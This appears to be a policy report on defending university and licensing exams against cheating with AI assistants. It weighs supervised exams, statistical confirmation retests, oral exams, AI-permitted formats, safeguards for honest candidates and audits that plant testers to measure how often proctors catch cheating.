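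The Office for Students (OfS), England's university regulator, intervened on 11 November after consulting more than 300 students and staff with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) gives the two organisations' view that good assessment "will often require" formats that keep AI out, such as exams, presentations and practical tests. Fleming, the OfS's strategy director, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). Universities that break the OfS's quality rules can be fined or lose funding.

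The Office for Students (OfS) did not ban unsupervised remote exams, though, or require any particular method. Fleming and Harrison-Graves worry that heavy-handed rules would hold back useful experiments. *Verifiable judgment*, from the higher-education think tank HEPI, proposes a stricter approach in which the OfS would audit each university's policy on AI in assessment as a condition of registration. McVitty (2026) argues in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that universities already know they have a problem, but most lack the money and a clear plan to solve it. The OfS's evidence comes from roundtables, interviews and an online survey (*Artificial intelligence in higher education*, 2026), so it shows what people think and report rather than how many students cheat.

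Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, objected to the OfS's mention of in-person exams. *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (Turner, 2026) quotes her as calling a return to them "the worst thing we could do as a whole-institution approach". She was rejecting exams as the general answer, not necessarily every exam. According to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), she thinks they test students' skills poorly.

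In *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, the e-Assessment Association, whose members include companies that sell exam technology, points out that an exam hall can confirm who is writing but may still test memory more than understanding. It argues that universities should also assess how well students use AI, because graduates will work with it. The association wants universities to tighten insecure remote exams with identity checks, online invigilation and human review rather than abandon them. It compares AI to calculators, which schools learned to accommodate.

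The comparison with calculators supports Newton's argument at least as much. English pupils still take one of their GCSE maths papers without a calculator, because schools want to know what pupils can do alone. A calculator helps with only part of most exam questions, whereas an AI assistant can often answer the whole question. The association also says the technology to secure remote exams already exists, but gives no detection rates.

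The two sides partly agree. The association accepts that remote exams without effective safeguards are vulnerable, and the former business secretary Vince Cable, who endorsed Newton's report, would allow remote exams that are "fully secure". No exam is fully secure, including one in a hall, so the disagreement is about how much cheating is acceptable in a remote exam. Neither side proposes a number. The question seems easy to settle for unsupervised exams that decide a grade, because a student with an AI assistant faces almost no risk of detection, but it is much harder for proctored exams.

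### Supervising the decisive exam

An exam body can move only the exam that decides the result into a supervised room and leave practice tests and early stages at home, where cheaters mostly harm their own preparation. ICAEW does something like this by allowing home exams at the first level of its qualification. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, likewise argues that universities can protect their final grades without scrapping coursework.

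The best evidence for supervision comes from the ALEKS mathematics test, where signs of AI use appeared only among unsupervised students. Some universities with long-standing honour codes have also moved towards supervision. Jewish World Review reports that in 2026 Stanford began to allow proctored exams and Princeton began to require them.

The cost of moving exams in person is mainly rooms, staff and travel. The 68 British universities that gave Newton and Draper a figure had set an average of 246 unmonitored online exams each. A university that moved all 246 into a three-week exam period, with two sessions a day, would need to fit about eight more exams into every session. Licensing bodies also have to find enough seats in the right places, as LSAC did. OES, a company that supports online degrees, warns that compulsory face-to-face exams would burden working and mature students most. OES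 has an interest in online study, but these students often chose it because they couldn't easily travel.

In-person supervision still misses some cheating. Staff may overlook a hidden device or take bribes, and a candidate who memorised stolen questions looks like any other candidate.

### Confirmation tests

A confirmation test is a short supervised test that checks whether a candidate earned an earlier remote score, however they might have cheated. But scores also vary by luck, so the test can miss small dishonest gains.

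Suppose the scale runs from 120 to 180, like the LSAT's, and each test has a standard error of 2.6 points. This is the typical distance between a candidate's score and their true level. The difference between two scores contains both errors, so its standard error is larger:

√(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7

About 95% of honest candidates will have two scores within roughly 7 points of each other (1.96 × 3.7), and only 2.5% will have their score fall by more than that. If the exam body investigates these larger falls, its chance of noticing a cheater depends on how much the cheater gained.

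| Points gained by cheating | Chance that the score falls by more than about 7 |
|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 2.5% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 15 | 98% |

A confirmation test would expose most people who cheated to get a nearly perfect score but miss nearly three-quarters of those who cheated to gain 5 points. Those 5 points may be all a borderline candidate needs.

A shorter test is cheaper but less precise. Halving the number of questions would raise its standard error to about 3.7 points, so only a fall of at least about 9 points could be distinguished from measurement error. The chance of detecting a 10-point gain would drop from 78% to about 60%.

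The exam body also has to choose fairly whom to retest. People with very high scores have usually had some good luck, so their second scores tend to be lower even if they are honest. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who scored 20 points above average would lose about 1.4 points on average.

Testing everyone in person would remove much of the convenience of a remote exam, so an exam body might test only a random sample. In the earlier deterrence example, a candidate with an AI assistant would cheat unless the risk of getting caught exceeded 19%. To create that risk for someone who gains 10 points by cheating, the exam body would have to test about a quarter of all candidates.

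An honest candidate may do badly the second time because of illness, nerves or a long gap since studying, so a large drop in score should lead to another supervised test, not a penalty. If the exam body acted only after two large drops, it would wrongly suspect about 0.5% of honest candidates instead of 2.5%. The rate doesn't fall further because both supervised scores are compared with the same first score, which may have been lucky.

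It would be simpler to treat the remote exam as a first round. Candidates who pass it take a full supervised exam, and only the second score counts. The exam body then doesn't need to accuse anyone whose score falls. If half the candidates fail the first round, only the other half have to travel. Cheaters may take up seats in the second round, but their first score won't help them pass it.

No licensing body appears to have published a trial of confirmation tests. The closest case is Roberto Serrano's economics class at Brown, whose average roughly halved between the take-home midterm and the supervised final. AInauten's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that only two of the 59 students came within 10% of their midterm score. A gap that large is clear without careful statistics, though part of it may reflect harder or different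 material.

Of the 27 students who left the course or missed the final, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm, according to Fortune (2026). If candidates can keep their remote score by skipping the confirmation test, the candidates who most need testing will skip it. But absence doesn't prove cheating, so the exam body could leave the score unconfirmed, offer another date, and allow an alternative for people who can't attend.

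### Why new questions don't stop an AI assistant

Stolen questions help only if later candidates get the same ones. Suppose an exam has 100 questions drawn at random from a bank of 1,000, and a thief copies one complete exam. A later candidate who buys the copy can expect to recognise about ten questions. If the exam body writes new questions for every sitting, the copy is no use once that sitting is over.

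If an AI assistant answers 95% of new questions correctly, it helps a candidate about as much on a new exam as on an old one. New questions would therefore have hindered the services that sold LSAT content, but not a candidate using an AI assistant on a hidden phone.

New questions are expensive to develop. An exam body has to learn how hard a question is before it can compare scores fairly between sittings, usually by trying the question out on real candidates without counting their answers. Those candidates can leak it. AI can now draft questions cheaply, but the exam body still has to find out how hard they are.

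### Oral exams and observed practice

An oral exam is a good check on written work because the examiner can ask why the candidate chose an answer and then change the facts of the question. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study of students' views on assessment and AI, found that some students were handing in work they couldn't fully explain.

The University of Pennsylvania's teaching centre describes "a massive shift toward in-person assessments" at the university, both written and oral, according to Barrie 360. This shows that teachers find in-person assessment promising, but it doesn't show how many cheaters the method exposes. A student may use AI to write an essay and then study it well enough to defend it. This may not be much of a failure for a university that mainly wants the student to understand the subject.

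Oral exams take a lot of staff time. ACCA had 119,662 candidates in June 2026. Giving each of them one 20-minute conversation would have taken about 40,000 examiner hours, or twice that with two examiners. Short conversations also cover few topics, so results depend more on luck, and candidates examined early in the day can tell later candidates the questions.

Oral exams can also reward speaking skill over knowledge. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may end up rewarding the "gift of the gab" when they haven't taught students to speak well. Candidates who stammer, have severe anxiety or work in a second language may score lower than their knowledge deserves. The examiner also sees the candidate, so marking can't be anonymous as it can be for written papers. Recording the conversation and marking it against fixed criteria would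 reduce this problem but not remove it.

Holding the conversation by video saves travel but is much less secure. An AI assistant could listen to the question and display a reply, so the examiner would again have to watch for pauses and eye movements as signs of cheating.

Institutions could also use observed practice, in which a supervisor repeatedly watches the candidate interview a client, examine a patient or check a company's stock over a period of months. Few people could keep up an impersonation for that long or consult a hidden device every time. The method suits professions that already require training at work, such as auditing, but would make little sense for university admission.

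A workplace supervisor's approval can be unreliable because an employer who needs more qualified staff has a reason to approve candidates, and standards differ between workplaces. Supervisors may also see only routine tasks, so they might not notice that a candidate cheated on exam questions about rare but dangerous situations.

Work collected over a course is much more convincing evidence if staff have watched the student produce at least some of it. Otherwise, a student could fake improvement by asking a model for a weak draft in September and a better one in December. That possibility casts doubt on the claim in AACSB's *Assuring Learning When Students Work With AI* (2026), an article from the business-school accreditor, that AI "cannot fake a growth pattern portfolio across a semester".

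### Exams that permit AI

If candidates may use AI, an exam body no longer has to detect its use. The University of Bath has a "two lane model" in which every assessment either takes place in a closed setting without AI or assumes that students will use AI. This model rules out the worst case, where a university forbids AI but can't enforce the ban.

The exam has to change too. If a model can score 94% alone, an exam that lets candidates use it would mostly measure whether they can copy. A better task might ask candidates to correct a plausible AI-written legal opinion that contains several mistakes, or give them new facts halfway through that change the right advice. Such tasks take a lot of work to write and may stop working when a better model can find the mistakes itself, so the exam body would have to test every exam on current models before using it.

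Access to AI would also have to be equal. Josh Freeman of the OfS has pointed out that students who can pay for better AI services may get better grades. An exam body could solve this by giving every candidate the same model, but it would then have to keep the model available and unchanged for the whole sitting.

Permitting AI doesn't stop a candidate from using a proxy test-taker or getting help from a knowledgeable friend, so a high-stakes exam would still need identity checks and supervision. An exam that permits AI also doesn't show what a person knows without help. A doctor in an emergency or a lawyer in court may have no time to consult a model, and someone who knows too little may not notice that its answer is wrong. Licensing bodies will probably need some exams that permit AI and some that don't.

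### What users of exam scores can do

Employers, licensing boards, admissions offices and visa authorities usually see only a score. They could ask the exam body how it obtained it:

- Did candidates test at home or in a centre, and on whose equipment?
- Did a person watch live, review a recording, or look only at what software flagged?
- How many planted cheaters has the exam body sent through the system, and how many did it catch?
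- What happens to a score after a flag, and how often does a candidate clear their name?

Newton's report recommends that universities describe their assessment methods on degree transcripts, according to The Spectator's *Universities must urgently crack down on AI exam cheating* (2026). This would let an employer see whether a first-class degree rests on supervised exams or take-home essays. Labelling individual scores as "remote" would be riskier for admission and licensing tests. Almost everyone who takes the LSAT at home now has a medical or distance exemption, so the label could reveal that someone is disabled. Score users can get most of what they need from information about the test as a whole.

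They can also test people again. An employer could give finalists a one-hour supervised task drawn from the job, and a university could check new students' English or mathematics in the first week, when extra teaching can still help. Some large employers have dropped degree requirements and rely on their own assessments, but these are also insecure if applicants take them online without supervision. Repeated testing also takes up more of applicants' time, especially if every employer sets its own exam.

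Visa authorities have to be more careful, because the consequences are severe. The Home Office's treatment of TOEIC candidates shows the danger of treating a test provider's suspicion as proof. An officer could instead speak with applicants whose results are in doubt before deciding, or offer them a supervised test at the government's expense. A test taken years later would prove little about the original result, since people's English may improve or decline after they arrive.

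Licensing boards can limit the damage from a score gained by cheating by supervising people's first months of practice. A new lawyer might need a colleague's approval for court filings, and a new accountant might need a second signature. Supervision also protects the public from newcomers who are honest but incompetent. It would be a heavy burden for people who want to practise alone or live where few supervisors are available, so a board might require it only for the riskiest kinds of work.

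Finally, institutions can rely less on one exam. If an admissions office gives a test half the weight instead of all of it, 10 points gained by cheating add 5 to the applicant's total. But this helps only if the rest of the application is harder to fake than the exam. Personal statements and coursework are easier to produce with AI than answers in a supervised exam, so shifting weight to them could make cheating more rewarding. Supervised school exams, interviews and references from people who have watched the applicant work are better choices.

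### Protecting honest candidates

Any system that looks for cheaters will flag some honest people, and when cheating is rare, most flags are wrong. An exam body should therefore use a flag only as a reason to look at the evidence. The second reviewer should judge the recording before seeing the software's result, because Duolingo's proctors often upheld flags that researchers had invented. The same caution applies to AI-text detectors, which the OfS and Advance HE also found unreliable.

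Candidates can defend themselves only if they know what they are accused of. The notice of an allegation should include the exact time of each incident, the rule in question and a free copy of the recording and logs. It should also identify whether software, a live proctor or a later reviewer raised the suspicion. Exam bodies can keep the technical details of some detection methods private so that cheating services can't use them, but an independent expert should be able to examine those details, and the exam body shouldn't rely on evidence that nobody outside it has checked.

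Handling cases quickly matters almost as much. In California, candidates waited two months to be told they were accused, and ACCA cases can take a year and a half to reach a hearing. An exam body could promise a notice within two weeks and a decision within six, and release the score if it misses a deadline without good reason. Releasing scores this way might let some cheaters keep their results, as Tilburg's pardon did, but it would give the exam body a strong reason to hire enough reviewers.

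While a case is open, the candidate should be able to register for the next sitting, and the exam body should not report the accusation to employers or character panels. A free supervised retest can settle many cases with unclear evidence. It should be voluntary, and the exam body should tell the candidate beforehand how it will treat the result. Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and doesn't work for the proctoring company.

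Exam bodies should make arrangements for candidates with disabilities before exam day. Any approved toilet break, screen reader or unusual movement should be recorded where the proctor will see it, so that candidates don't have to explain their health to a stranger during a timed exam. Candidates who can't use webcam proctoring should have a supervised alternative at no extra cost.

These protections are expensive, and a company bidding for a contract on price has little reason to offer them. Governments and professional bodies could require them in the contract and tie payment to meeting deadlines and to how many accusations survive an appeal. Such payments would need careful design, because a company that loses money for every failed accusation may accuse fewer cheaters.

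### Planted cheaters and published results

An exam body could plant testers who cheat in every large sitting. They should otherwise behave like ordinary candidates, and the proctors shouldn't know who they are. Some should use an AI assistant on a phone or wearable throughout the exam, because no published test of proctoring yet includes detection counts for this kind of cheating.

The number of testers needed depends on how small a difference the exam body wants to detect. About 100 in each setting would usually be enough if 40% were caught at home and 60% in a centre. If the true rates were 50% and 60%, the exam body would need nearly 400 in each. It could combine several sittings, provided security hadn't changed much between them.

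An institution should also send in honest testers, including people with dark skin, tics, poor eyesight or a slow connection, and count how often proctors interrupt or accuse them. Otherwise a proctoring company could improve its detection rate by flagging more candidates, whether or not they cheated.

The results should include the number of attempts and detections for each broad type of cheating, what the proctor did, and whether the exam body would have cancelled the score. An outside auditor should choose the testers and publish the figures, because both the exam body and its contractor would prefer favorable figures.

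A serious objection to publishing detection rates is that a figure of 10% might encourage more candidates to cheat. Exam bodies can reduce this risk by withholding the exact methods and fixing the worst weaknesses before publishing. But sellers of cheating services already have a reason to find out what works and advertise it. If the figures stay secret, the employers, universities and governments that trust the scores are the most likely to be misled.

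The cost is modest for a large exam. If each tester cost $1,000 in fees, wages and administration, 200 testers would cost $200,000, or less than $8 per candidate for a sitting the size of the LSAT's in August 2025. A small licensing body couldn't afford this alone, but several bodies that use the same proctoring company could share a test of its proctoring. Large score users could also insist on such a test. The Home Office already plans "mystery shopping" for its new English exam, and it could make a minimum detection rate a condition of launching the exam.
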